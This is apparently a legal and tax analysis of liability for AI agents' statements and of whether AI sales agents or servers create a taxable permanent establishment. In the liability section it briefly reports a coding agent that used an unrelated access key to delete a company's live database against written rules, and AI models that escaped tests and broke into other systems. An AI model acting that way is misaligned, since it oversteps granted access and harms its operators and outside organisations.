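The act's effect is narrower than it sounds, because the worker must still prove each element of the claim, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault. In California, the scanner company could not argue that the AI agent acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the answer, which is much the same argument in a form the act allows. The act probably matters most where a defendant would claim that the software's decision broke the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. *Acting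 with AI* similarly notes that the act does not settle how to allocate responsibility between the user, the developer and the system's design.

Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a business that breaks a law enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. The statute does not create a duty to test software or give accident victims a new claim. The scanner company also sells to warehouses, which may not count as consumers under the state's consumer protection laws. The statute would therefore do little for the worker, but it matters more to a shop that sells to households.

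### The Federal Trade Commission's position

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business conduct, and it does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, promised to resist the idea that AI agents "break loose" or have wills of their own, according to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026). He compared agents to a hammer, whose user should bear the consequences. He claimed that when companies had blamed a runaway agent, the records later showed that someone had instructed it.

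Ferguson wants to apply existing law before Congress writes more. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan interprets his emphasis on audit trails as in effect a federal standard, under which businesses will need records of who authorised a task and within what limits. That reads too much into conference remarks. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no rule, statute or court ruling yet backs the remarks, and that a real case would depend on its facts.

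Ferguson's hammer analogy fits some cases better than others. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent running on an Anthropic model had a problem with its login credentials, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's live database in about nine seconds, violating written safety rules. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but the company's files held a key that allowed the deletion, and the cloud provider did not ask for a second confirmation. The case supports Ferguson's conclusion that humans are responsible but weakens his explanation that the software just follows orders.

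The scanner company's false certificate follows the same pattern, and the missing instruction would hardly matter to the FTC. A false statement about safety is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable buyer about something that affects the purchase. The FTC could order the company to stop, but private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the worker would have to seek compensation under another law.

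Developers face a more limited risk. In 2024 Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing software could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that a supplier of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. The same day, he supported action against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its own AI could do. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025. On Ferguson's view, the scanner company's software supplier would not be liable just because the software can produce false certificates, but might be if it had advertised that its agents never get facts wrong.

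The FTC has since begun examining developers' safety practices. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to Cerrudo's *FTC Demands Answers From OpenAI and Anthropic About AI Safety* (2026).

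In a series of cases in summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems (Stan (2026), *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that the actions of such agents are not independent of their creators, but that hacking laws apply poorly to them. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the difficulty is the word "intentionally" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company whose AI agent broke in unprompted may have been reckless without intending any access. The victim can still sue for negligence, but American courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss. A few days without working computers mostly causes that kind of loss.

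### Deployer and developer under European law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for death, injury and certain damage to property caused by a defective product. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The developer of an AI agent can therefore be liable as a manufacturer, and so can a business that substantially modifies the agent after release.

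The directive also eases the claimant's burden of proof. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. These rules help claimants most when outsiders cannot inspect the software. The directive covers only harm to people and their private property, so a business cannot use it to recover for a burnt warehouse.

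A burned worker at a German warehouse could claim that two products were defective, but the claim about the AI agent is the less promising one. Under the directive's preamble, software is a product but information is not. The Court of Justice of the European Union made a similar distinction under the old directive in 2021, when it held that a newspaper with dangerous advice about applying horseradish to the skin was not a defective product. A developer would argue that the false certificate is just bad information. The worker would answer that the software was supposed to give correct answers and didn't. No court has settled the point.

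A claim that the scanner is defective is stronger. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court considers how the seller presented it. A scanner that is safe in an ordinary warehouse can therefore be defective if its manufacturer presented it as safe among solvents. If the Ohio company makes the scanners or sells them under its own brand, it is liable as manufacturer, and its AI agent's answer becomes part of the evidence against it. It is open to argument whether a private chat counts as presentation in the same way as a label or an advertisement.

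The directive does not help someone in Moffatt's position, who lost only money. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. It would have helped claimants get evidence and let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. National law therefore still governs such claims, and it has its own version of the vicarious liability problem. Section 278 of the German Civil Code makes a business responsible for the fault of *persons* it uses to perform its obligations, and German scholars disagree about whether to extend it to software by analogy.

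### When the software company is the legal agent

American courts have begun to consider whether an AI supplier can be directly liable to people it never dealt with. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and received rejections, sometimes within hours. He sued Workday, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not his employer.

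In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the main claims proceed, because the federal discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over across the country. That order decided who could receive notice of the case and join it, and left open whether the software discriminated. Workday had told the court that employers rejected some 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period.

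The alleged legal agent in *Mobley* is Workday, the company, not its software. This avoids DeMott's objection, because a company can consent, owe duties and pay damages. But the theory rests on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it does not automatically apply to accidents or false statements. A supplier that only licenses software that the customer configures is less likely to be a legal agent than one that makes decisions on the customer's behalf.

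The same reasoning could bring vicarious liability back for the false certificate. Suppose the scanner company had paid a software firm to run its sales chat, and the firm had carelessly loaded the wrong product data. The firm is a legal person and was at fault. Businesses are usually not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but there is an exception for misstatements by a legal agent who appeared to have authority to make them. The worker could then sue the firm for negligence and the scanner company as vicariously liable for that negligence. This works only if a human or a company in the chain was careless.

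### Who pays in the end

A developer and a deployer may both be liable to the same victim, and their contract then determines how much of the cost each bears. Brinsa suggests asking who created the dangerous condition, who could reasonably have prevented the harm, what each company knew and what it had told its customers. In the case of the false certificate, most of the answers point to the scanner company, because it chose to let the AI agent discuss safety and it alone knew which certificates the scanner had. The answers would change if the developer had promised that the agent would answer only from the customer's own documents and the agent had invented the certificate anyway.

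Standard terms for business software commonly limit the supplier's total liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months and exclude indirect losses. Many AI suppliers' terms also make the customer responsible for checking the software's output. American courts generally enforce such terms between businesses, with exceptions for deliberate wrongdoing and often for gross negligence.

If the scanner company pays its developer $30,000 a year and has to pay the worker $400,000, a cap of this kind would leave it with at least $370,000 of the loss, even if the developer's mistake had caused the false answer. The cap does not bind the worker, who never signed the contract and can sue the developer for the full amount where the law allows a claim. The European directive likewise prevents manufacturers from limiting their liability to injured people by contract. But the developer's contract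 may also require the scanner company to reimburse it for third-party claims, in which case the company would have to repay whatever the worker recovered from the developer.

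## Permanent establishment through someone who concludes contracts

The scanner company sells $3 million of scanners a year in Germany, where it has no staff. Suppose it earns a $300,000 profit on those sales. The United States taxes the profit because the company is American, and Germany might want to tax some of it because the customers are German. The tax treaty between the two countries determines whether Germany may.

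### Why tax treaties have a threshold

If both countries taxed the whole $300,000, the company would pay more tax on a scanner sold in Hamburg than on one sold in Ohio. Countries sign tax treaties mainly to prevent this. Most treaties follow the Model Tax Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD also publishes an official guide to the model, called the Commentary. In the introduction to its update of the model, the OECD (2017) explains that a country generally gives up tax on some income on the understanding that the other country can tax it.

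Under Article 7 of the model, only a company's home country taxes its business profits, unless the company carries on business in the other country through a permanent establishment there. The other country may then tax only the profits that belong to the establishment. Without this requirement, a company with a few customers in each of 30 countries could have to file 30 profit tax returns, some of which would cost more to prepare than the tax due.

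According to the OECD's Commentary, a foreign company may have to register for value-added tax in a country where it has no permanent establishment, and the registration is irrelevant to whether it has one.

A company can have a permanent establishment in a country in two ways. One is through a fixed place of business, such as an office or a factory. (Whether the rented servers in Frankfurt are such a place is a separate question.) The other is through a dependent agent, a person who is not independent of the company and regularly concludes its contracts in the country. The Commentary gives the example of a salesman who often visits a major customer and takes orders in the purchasing director's office. That office is not at the disposal of the salesman's employer, so the employer has no fixed place of business there. But the salesman may still give the employer a permanent establishment by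 taking orders for it.

### From authority to the principal role

For forty years, Article 5(5) of the model applied to a person who could make contracts in a foreign company's name and regularly used that power in a "Contracting State", according to the older text reproduced in *Article 5*. (A "Contracting State" is a country that signed the treaty.) An Ohio company's salesperson who lives in Munich and signs orders there every week would meet this test, even if the company had no office in Germany.

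Companies found a way around the words "in the name of the enterprise". Suppose the scanner company set up a German subsidiary that sold scanners in its own name but on the Ohio company's account, for a commission of $20 each. Lawyers call such a seller a commissionaire. The subsidiary's staff would do all the selling in Germany, but Germany could tax only the profit on the commissions, because nobody there would sign contracts in the Ohio company's name.

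In *Zimmer* (2010), a British supplier of orthopaedic products sold through a French commissionaire. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found that the supplier had no permanent establishment in France because the commissionaire's contracts did not bind the supplier. Italy's Supreme Court had read the same wording more broadly in *Philip Morris* (2002), holding that taking part in negotiations could amount to authority to conclude contracts, even without a formal power to sign.

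In its *New Discussion Draft on Action 7* (2015), the OECD objected that a local subsidiary's sales force could negotiate and conclude sales of a foreign company's goods while much of the profit escaped local tax. It rewrote the permanent establishment article in its *Articles of the Model Convention with Respect to Taxes on Income* (2017). The new version covers a person who habitually concludes contracts, or who "habitually plays the principal role leading to the conclusion of contracts". The second case applies only if the company routinely concludes those contracts "without material modification".

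In the second case, a local salesperson settles everything with the customer and sends the papers abroad, where head office signs them without reading them. The Commentary associates the principal role with whoever convinced the customer to buy. In one of its examples, a subsidiary's employees persuade large customers to accept a foreign company's standard terms. The employees play the principal role even though the customers then place their orders on the company's website.

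In both versions, Article 5(6) exempts independent agents, such as a broker who works for many clients and bears the risks of the brokerage. The OECD narrowed this exemption in 2017.

| Element | Older wording | 2017 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A "person" | A "person" |
| Where | Exercises the authority in the country | Is "acting in" the country |
| What the person does | Has authority to conclude contracts and habitually uses it | Habitually concludes contracts, or habitually plays the principal role leading to them |
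| Which contracts | Those in the foreign company's name | Those in its name, those that transfer its property or the use of it, and those for its services |
| Exception | Independent agents in the ordinary course of their business | The same, except agents that work exclusively or almost exclusively for closely related companies |

A company is closely related if, for example, it owns more than half of the agent.

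### Which wording binds the scanner company

The treaty between the United States and Germany uses the older wording, "an authority to conclude contracts in the name of the enterprise" (germany.info, *Double Taxation*). The two countries signed the treaty in 1989 and amended it in 2006. The amending protocol (US Treasury Department, 2006) changes the articles on residence and business profits but not the one on permanent establishment.

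The 2017 rewrite did not change the treaty indirectly either. The OECD describes the new agent rules as "prospective only", so they do not affect the interpretation of older treaties. In *Proposed Base Erosion and Profit-Shifting Related Changes to the United Nations Model*, Peters (2017) proposed the same statement for the United Nations model treaty, which many developing countries follow. The United States also never signed the 2016 multilateral convention, through which other countries updated many of their treaties at once.

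### Testing each element

**Person.** An AI agent is unlikely to count as a person under the US–Germany treaty, even though the treaty's definition is open-ended and "includes but is not limited to an individual and a company". The US Treasury Department's *Treasury Department Technical Explanation of the Convention and Protocol* describes the definition as no different in substance from that of the American model treaty, which covers individuals, companies and other bodies of persons. An AI agent is none of these. Germany need not follow the American explanation, but Article 3(2) refers undefined terms to the law of the country applying the treaty, and German law does not treat software as a person.

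Germany would also need a power to tax under its own law, because a treaty limits taxes but does not create them. The relevant provision, section 13 of the German Fiscal Code, defines a permanent representative as a *person* who looks after a company's business on a lasting basis and follows its instructions.

The OECD addressed a simpler version of this problem about twenty years ago, when it added a passage on electronic commerce to the Commentary. Under that passage, a website cannot be a company's dependent agent because it is not a person. An AI agent that negotiates does far more than a website of that time, but the reasoning depends on legal status rather than ability, as DeMott's does in agency law.

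The AI agent is a tool, so its deals count as acts of the Ohio company, which is a person. But Germany cannot treat the company itself as the person who concludes contracts, because Article 5(5) concerns someone who acts on behalf of an enterprise, and a company does not represent itself. Otherwise, any mail-order firm that accepted orders from abroad would be its own dependent agent. The software's supplier is also a person, but it provides a program to many customers and does not make sales for any of them.

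**Acting in Germany.** The 1963 draft of the model covered a person "acting in a Contracting State". From 1977 the text referred instead to where the person exercises the authority, and the US–Germany treaty uses that version. The 2017 text restored "acting in". Under all three, something has to happen in the country claiming the tax.

A salesperson who telephones a customer in Munich from Ohio exercises authority in Ohio. By the same reasoning, an AI agent does not act in Germany just because a customer in Munich reads its messages on a screen. Its use of servers in Frankfurt is a better reason to place it in Germany. Yet the company could switch to a data centre in Virginia overnight without any customer noticing, and it would be strange if that switch alone determined whether the company had a dependent agent in Germany. A person's place of work is some evidence of their ties to a country,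 whereas the location of software may reflect only the price of computing.

The AI agent easily meets the requirements that it act on the company's behalf and do so habitually. It sells the company's scanners on the company's website, and if the average German order is for 20 scanners, it closes about 300 orders a year, more than one every working day.

**Authority to conclude contracts.** The AI agent confirms orders in the company's name, and the confirmations bind the company. But software cannot hold actual authority, so the older treaty wording does not quite fit. The 2017 wording fits better because it no longer mentions authority. The AI agent convinces the customer and settles the price, which is what the Commentary means by the principal role. Under a treaty with the new text, the company would avoid a permanent establishment only because the agent is not a person, and perhaps because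 it does not act in Germany.

The scanner company therefore has no permanent establishment through a dependent agent under either wording. This result is fairly secure as long as nobody in Germany is involved in the sales.

### A German employee who reviews the deals

After the 40% discount, the company might hire a German speaker in Leipzig to check each order during the customers' working hours. The AI agent still negotiates, but no contract exists until the employee approves it.

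The company now has a permanent establishment in Germany because it added an employee's approval as a safeguard. The employee is a person who approves about 300 orders a year there and has authority to commit the company, and an employee cannot rely on the exception for independent agents. CarMax's arrangement, in which software handles the enquiry and an employee closes the sale, would have the same effect if it operated across a border.

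The company could confine the employee to orders with a discount above 15%, say 40 a year. That is probably still often enough to count as habitual, but the treaty creates a permanent establishment only "in respect of any activities which that person undertakes for the enterprise". Germany's claim would then start from those 40 orders rather than all 300, although working out the profit on them is a further problem.

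The result is less certain if the employee only recommends approval and a manager in Ohio gives it. The older wording, read literally, does not apply because the employee has no authority to conclude contracts. The Conseil d'État has since moved away from such literal readings. Duboille and Levit, in *Conseil d’Etat recharacterises the existence of a PE in the digital economy*, describe how it took a broad view of "dependent agent" in a case about an Irish digital company whose French affiliate settled the terms of deals with customers, while the Irish company's signature was a formality. A German court is not bound by a French ruling on another treaty, but the tax authority could cite it if the Ohio manager approved everything within seconds. The company would have a much stronger defence if the manager rejected or changed a fair number of orders.

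The 2017 wording might favor the company here, even though the OECD rewrote the rule to reach whoever persuades the customer. Under that wording, a salesperson who wins over customers plays the principal role even if head office signs. AI agents have begun to do this persuading, and here one has done it before the order reaches the employee in Leipzig. If the employee checks the price and stock and the manager in Ohio concludes the contract, software plays the principal role and no person in Germany does.

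An employee's home may also count as a fixed place of business. KPMG's *Navigating permanent establishment risk in a remote work era* observes that cross-border home working became common during the pandemic and has lasted. Under the OECD's November 2025 update to the Commentary, a home where someone spends less than half of their working time over twelve months is generally not a place of business of the employer. Above that level, the answer depends largely on whether the employer has a commercial reason for the person to be in that country, such as meeting customers there.

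The update left the Commentary on dependent agents unchanged. An employee who approves contracts from home in Leipzig one day a week may therefore avoid creating a permanent establishment under the home-office guidance but still create one under Article 5(5). In January 2026, business groups were still asking for clearer rules on workers abroad, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Pressed for More Guidance on Permanent Establishment Rules* (2026). In *Rethinking Permanent Establishments in an Era of Tax Transparency*, Cotroneo, Di Gialluca and colleagues (2026) compared Italy, the United Kingdom and Germany and found that countries are adopting the changes unevenly.

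### A German reseller that runs the AI agent

Now suppose the company employs nobody in Germany, but a German business puts the AI agent on its own website. The software hardly matters, because the German business is a person and the AI agent is its tool. The result depends on whose scanners the German business sells and in whose name.

If the reseller buys scanners for $350 each and sells them at whatever price its AI agent can get, it is selling its own goods under its own contracts. The Ohio company therefore has no permanent establishment under either wording, and Germany taxes the reseller's profit in the ordinary way.

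If the reseller takes orders in the Ohio company's name for a commission, it is acting as a legal agent with authority to conclude contracts, and the Ohio company must rely on the exception for independent agents. The first part of that exception requires the reseller to be independent, which depends on how closely the company directs it and who bears the business risk. The reseller has a good claim to independence if it designs its own sales process, but a weak one if it only hosts an AI agent whose instructions and price limits were written in Ohio.

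The reseller must also be acting in the ordinary course of its business. In a German case described in Mondaq's *Tax Treaty Independent Agent and Permanent Establishment*, a German company mostly sold products on its own account and did some agency work on the side. A lower court found that the agency work fell outside its ordinary business, but the Federal Tax Court reversed, holding that the work should be compared with what agents of that sort typically do. This helps a reseller that takes on an AI agent as a sideline, but few agents have run AI sales software for long enough for anyone to know what is typical.

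If the reseller sells in its own name on the Ohio company's account, it is a commissionaire, and the two wordings give different answers.

| Who is in Germany | US–Germany treaty | 2017 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the AI agent makes every sale | No | No |
| An employee who approves each order | Yes | Yes |
| An employee who recommends orders that Ohio routinely approves | Uncertain | Uncertain, as the AI agent does the persuading |
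| A reseller that buys the scanners and resells them | No | No |
| A reseller that takes orders in the Ohio company's name | Yes, unless independent | Yes, unless independent |
| A reseller that sells in its own name on the Ohio company's account | Probably not | Yes, unless independent |

Ownership matters more under the 2017 wording, under which a subsidiary that sells only for its parent is never independent. Under the US–Germany treaty, the Ohio company's control does not by itself make the subsidiary a permanent establishment, though it may be evidence that the subsidiary follows the company's instructions.

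### Does the article fail?

If the company had a salesperson in Munich until last year and then replaced that person with the AI agent, Germany would have lost its right to tax any of the company's profit, even though the customers and sales are the same. Tax writers disagree about whether that is a defect.

Two articles with opposing titles appeared in the 18 May 2026 issue of the trade journal Tax Notes International. Lucas Gribinski's is *Autonomous AI and PEs: Why Article 5 of the OECD Model Tax Convention Fails* ("PE" means permanent establishment), and Lucas de Lima Carvalho's is *Agentic AI as a Permanent Establishment*. A sequel to Gribinski's article in the next issue has the subtitle *Why Existing Reforms Fall Short*. Other writers have given reasons for thinking that Article 5 no longer works.

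Nyamongo, in *Rethinking the Nexus Rules in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that permanent establishment depends on a fixed place and on human activity, and that autonomous AI breaks the link to human activity. Cateni Innocenti (2026), in *Beyond Artificial Avoidance*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, concludes that the 2017 reform is effective against commissionaires but still presupposes an identifiable person who acts in the country and brings about the contracts. The thesis blames the connection that treaties require between a business and a country, rather than the rule about agents, and recommends adding a test based on economic presence.

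That diagnosis seems right. If the company sold the same 6,000 scanners at a fixed price from an ordinary web page, without an AI agent, Germany would still collect no tax on the profits from its German customers. Any problem with that result therefore predates AI agents, and a better definition of "agent" would not fix it.

The argument for treating the AI agent itself as a permanent establishment is that it does the salesperson's job. The OECD has already shifted its focus from the form of the contract to the work behind it, and a company should arguably not be able to avoid a tax by automating the job of the person who triggered it. One practical objection is that an AI agent, unlike a salesperson who lives in one country, would be equally present in every country with a customer. A small exporter could then have to file the 30 tax returns that the threshold exists to prevent. The company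 could also avoid the tax by replacing negotiation with a published price list. It would be hard to justify taxing a seller that uses a chat window but not a rival that makes the same sales from a price list.

Another possibility is to make the software a taxpayer. *Spiritus Ex Machina*, a 2019 article in the journal Intertax, proposed to address autonomous AI through the concepts of personality and residence. For the scanner company, this would only add a taxpayer with no money of its own, and someone would still have to decide where it was resident for tax purposes.

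Others think the present rules are good enough. Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *No Need to Reboot*, conclude that "radical changes are not necessary". All four work at the accounting firm KPMG, though they write in their own names. They discuss cloud companies that supply AI, a business they find much like other cloud services, so the article is little help with an AI agent that sells goods. Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, warn that taxes aimed specifically at AI risk being inefficient, with the burden ultimately falling on people. This counts against a rule under which using an AI agent triggers tax.

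The best defence of the present result is that treaties have always let a mail-order firm sell abroad without paying foreign profit tax, because the threshold depends on how far a business has established itself in a country rather than how much it sells there. On this view, Germany lost its claim because the company really did leave. Anyone who objects to that result is objecting to the threshold itself, as several governments have done.

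### Tests that need no representative

Harpaz (2025), in *Global Tax Wars in the Digital Era*, calls the permanent establishment standard flawed in an economy where businesses can reach consumers without a physical presence. Countries that agree have mostly chosen tests based on a company's dealings with local customers or users, regardless of whether it has a representative there.

| Test | Threshold | What it covers |
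|---|---|---|
| India, significant economic presence | Payments of 20 million rupees a year (roughly $200,000), or 300,000 users | Sales of goods, services or property to people in India; or continuous soliciting of, or interaction with, users there |
| Nigeria, significant economic presence (2020 order) | 25 million naira a year (under $20,000) | Digital services, and goods or services sold through a digital platform |
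| UN Model, Article 12B | None | Payments for automated digital services |
| UK digital services tax | £500 million worldwide and £25 million from UK users | Revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces |

India added significant economic presence to its tax law in 2018 and set the thresholds in 2021. The scanner company would meet the sales threshold by selling about 400 scanners at list price. The user threshold of 300,000 people matters more to a business with an AI agent, since conversations may count as interaction even if nobody buys anything. Software can keep up a dialogue with that many people, which no human sales team of ordinary size could do.

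India's treaties limit the effect of this law. Indian law lets a foreign company rely on a treaty that is more favourable to it. The treaty with the United States still requires a permanent establishment, so the Indian test has little practical effect on an American company's profits from selling goods. India has not settled the older questions either. According to EY (2025), a working paper from the government think tank NITI Aayog found that tax authorities and tribunals apply the country's rules inconsistently.

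Nigeria has no income tax treaty with the United States, so the scanner company would have no such protection there. Its 2020 order also applied to a foreign business that aimed its website at Nigerians, for example by quoting prices in naira. An AI agent could easily do this on its own if a customer asked for a quotation in naira. One such reply probably would not amount to the "sustained" interaction that the order required, but a company that routinely allowed them would be in a weaker position.

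The UN added Article 12B to its model treaty in 2021. It lets a country tax payments that its residents make to a foreign company for automated digital services, meaning services over the internet that need very little human involvement from the provider. The two countries negotiate a maximum rate, and the company may ask to pay tax on a share of its profit instead. The article applies only where countries have put it in their treaty, and the US–Germany treaty has no similar provision. It would not cover scanner sales, because a scanner is not a service. It would be a better fit for a developer that charged foreign businesses a subscription for AI agents.

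Digital services taxes fall on revenue instead of profit, which is how governments keep them outside tax treaties. The British tax takes 2% of the revenue it covers. France set its thresholds in 2019 at €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France. With $3 million of German sales, the scanner company is far below thresholds like these, and a shop that sells only its own goods is not an online marketplace. Governments designed these taxes for the largest technology groups, most of them American, and the United States has opposed the taxes. Poland was nevertheless going ahead with one in May 2026, according to Tax Notes International.

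The OECD countries have tried for years to replace these taxes with a common rule. Their main proposal, Pillar One, would have given market countries a share of the profits of groups with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%, even if a group had no permanent establishment there. Tax Notes International reported in May 2026 that US Treasury official Ken Kies said the current talks on digital taxation would not finish by the end of the year.

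## Servers, unstaffed establishments and the profit taxed there

The AI agent cannot be the scanner company's dependent agent in Germany because it is not a person. But it runs on machines in Frankfurt, and a machine can count as a fixed place of business, which also creates a permanent establishment.

### A place at the company's disposal

Article 5(1) of the OECD model defines a permanent establishment as a "fixed place of business" through which a company carries on some or all of its business. The company must have the place at its disposal, the place must have some permanence, and the company must do more there than preparatory or auxiliary work. The UN Tax Committee's *Proposed Changes to the Commentary on Article 5 (Permanent Establishment)* (2020) reproduces the OECD Commentary on these conditions and proposes adopting most of it for the UN model.

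A place is at a company's disposal if the company has the effective power to use it. The company needs no lease, and the place can be at its disposal even if it occupies the premises illegally. But a haulier that unloads at a customer's dock every day for years does not have the dock at its disposal, because its presence there is too limited. Countries have normally found no permanent establishment where business at a place lasted less than six months.

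A permanent establishment does not require staff. Under the Commentary, a company that installs vending machines abroad may have a permanent establishment there if it also runs and maintains them for its own account, but not if it only leases them to others.

### Pipelines and servers

In the leading German case on unstaffed establishments, decided in October 1996, the Federal Tax Court held that an underground pipeline carrying oil through Germany was a permanent establishment, although the Dutch company that owned the operation ran it from the Netherlands and had no staff in Germany. Austria followed the judgment and, according to the Austrian Finance Ministry's *Wasserleitungen als Betriebstätte* (2007), applied it to a data cable several kilometres long.

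In 2001 a tax court in Schleswig-Holstein extended the reasoning to a server, as Loh (2002) reports in *Lower Court Sees Server as Permanent Establishment*. A German company owned an automatic server in Switzerland, from which Swiss customers retrieved paid content on their television sets. The court held that the server was a permanent establishment. Sending out information was the company's only business, so it could not be preparatory to any other activity. The case was on appeal when Loh wrote, and he thought a reversal possible.

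The German finance ministry still holds that an establishment needs no staff. Its draft guidance of February 2026 gives pipelines, wind turbines and solar plants as examples of unstaffed establishments, according to Bendlinger (2026), *Neue deutsche Verwaltungsgrundsätze zur Auslegung des Betriebsstättenbegriffs*.

Under the OECD Commentary, a website cannot be a place of business because it consists of software and data and has no location. The server that stores it is equipment with a physical location, which can be a fixed place of business of the company that operates the server. The server's mobility matters only if the company actually moves it. An AI agent is also software, so whether the scanner company has a fixed place of business in Germany depends on the machine that runs the agent.

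Not all countries accept the rule on servers. HMRC's *Non-residents trading in the UK*, part of the British tax authority's internal manual, states that a server alone cannot be an online seller's permanent establishment, whether the seller owns or rents it. In the 2014 text of the *Commentary on Article 5 Concerning the Definition of Permanent Establishment*, Chile and Greece did not fully accept the passage on electronic commerce, and Portugal reserved the right not to follow it. An OECD advisory group that began work in 1999 considered excluding servers, or all unstaffed activity, from the definition of a permanent establishment.

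One practical argument for the British position is that a company can easily move a server, whereas an oil pipeline to a German refinery has to run through Germany, so the rule mostly catches companies that did not know about it.

### The rented cloud in Frankfurt

The scanner company rents computing capacity from a cloud provider. Under the Commentary, an ordinary hosting contract does not put the server at the customer's disposal, even if the customer chose the server and its location. The company therefore has no permanent establishment in Frankfurt, even though its AI agent negotiates and takes orders there all day.

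Plowgian and colleagues reach the same conclusion about data centres that run AI services. They think a foreign company has a data centre at its disposal only if it owns or leases the servers, or if its employees are regularly present there. They believe that such arrangements are uncommon. Their firm, KPMG, advises companies that benefit from this conclusion, but their view of rented capacity stays close to the Commentary. They also warn that some tax authorities are already making novel arguments about data centres.

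The position is less clear when a company rents a whole server from a cloud provider and no other customer uses it. If the scanner company took one for three years and its staff in Ohio administered it, a tax inspector could call the contract a lease, whatever its title. The UN Tax Committee recognises that businesses might draft hosting contracts to avoid a permanent establishment that the facts would justify, and notes that anti-avoidance rules may then apply.

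Germany also reserved its position in the 2014 Commentary on whether a right to use capacity in another company's pipelines or communication cables could put them at the user's disposal, but the reservation does not mention servers. Under the 2026 draft guidance, a company normally has equipment at its disposal only if it holds a legal position that nobody can simply withdraw or change against its will. An ordinary cloud customer has no such right over any particular machine, because the provider can usually move the customer's software to another one.

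### A server the company owns

Suppose the company buys a server for its AI agent and keeps it in a locked cabinet in a Frankfurt data centre for two years, while staff in Ohio run it remotely. The company owns and operates the equipment, which stays in one place for well over six months. Under the German draft, even a locker or filing cabinet reserved for a business can provide the necessary tie to a place, so a locked server cabinet should too.

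The AI agent weakens the company's case that its server does only preparatory work. Under the Commentary, a retailer's server that only advertises or displays a catalogue is preparatory, because the retailer's business is selling goods, not running servers. It stops being preparatory if the typical functions of a sale take place there, such as concluding the contract, processing the payment and delivering the product. A server cannot deliver a scanner, but the AI agent persuades the customer, settles the price and confirms the order, which is probably enough to make the server's work more than preparatory.

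The company might try to keep the server's work preparatory by having a computer in Ohio confirm each order. A tax inspector would reply that bargaining is itself a core function of a company that sells at negotiated prices. The company would also need the treaty for this defence, because German domestic law has no exception for preparatory work.

| What the company has in Frankfurt | At its disposal? | More than preparatory? | Permanent establishment? |
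|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud capacity that runs the AI agent | No | Probably | No |
| A whole rented machine that runs the AI agent | Arguably | Probably | Uncertain |
| Its own server, which only displays a catalogue | Yes | No | No |
| Its own server, which runs the AI agent | Yes | Probably | Probably |

### Fixed establishments in VAT

Value-added tax uses a stricter test. A company's "fixed establishment" in a country helps determine where it supplies services, and whether the company or its business customer must account for the tax. EU law requires the establishment to be sufficiently permanent and to have a suitable structure of both human and technical resources.

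The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test in *Titanium* (2021). A Jersey company owned a property in Vienna, let it to two businesses and hired an Austrian firm to manage it. The court held that the property was not a fixed establishment because the owner had no staff of its own in Austria. On that reasoning, the scanner company's own server in Frankfurt would not be a fixed establishment for VAT, even if it were a permanent establishment for profit tax.

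The United Kingdom still broadly follows the EU test, according to VATupdate's *VAT Concepts Explained* (2026), but in Switzerland a server can be enough for VAT if it is central to the company's core business.

Advisers have begun to doubt whether the staffing requirement suits automated businesses. Bloomberg Tax's *Automation Complicates Interpretation of EU Fixed Establishment Rule* (2024) reports that speakers at a conference in Brussels expected more litigation as companies manage their facilities remotely. VATupdate's *The concept of fixed establishments in VAT is causing quite a stir* (2024) reports that the tax expert Simon Cornielje has raised the same doubt but sees no systematic need to lower the threshold. His caution makes sense because, if a server alone were enough, a business could change the place of its supplies by moving the server.

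The requirement is harder to apply to a business that has no staff anywhere. According to an April 2026 summary on VATupdate, EU VAT rules can still apply to "zero-person companies" run by AI systems, but only through a human anchor such as a director or founder. Cloud servers and AI agents alone are unlikely to amount to a fixed establishment. If a founder in Lisbon set up such a company and left it to run, Portugal would be the obvious place to look for the taxpayer, even if every customer were in Germany.

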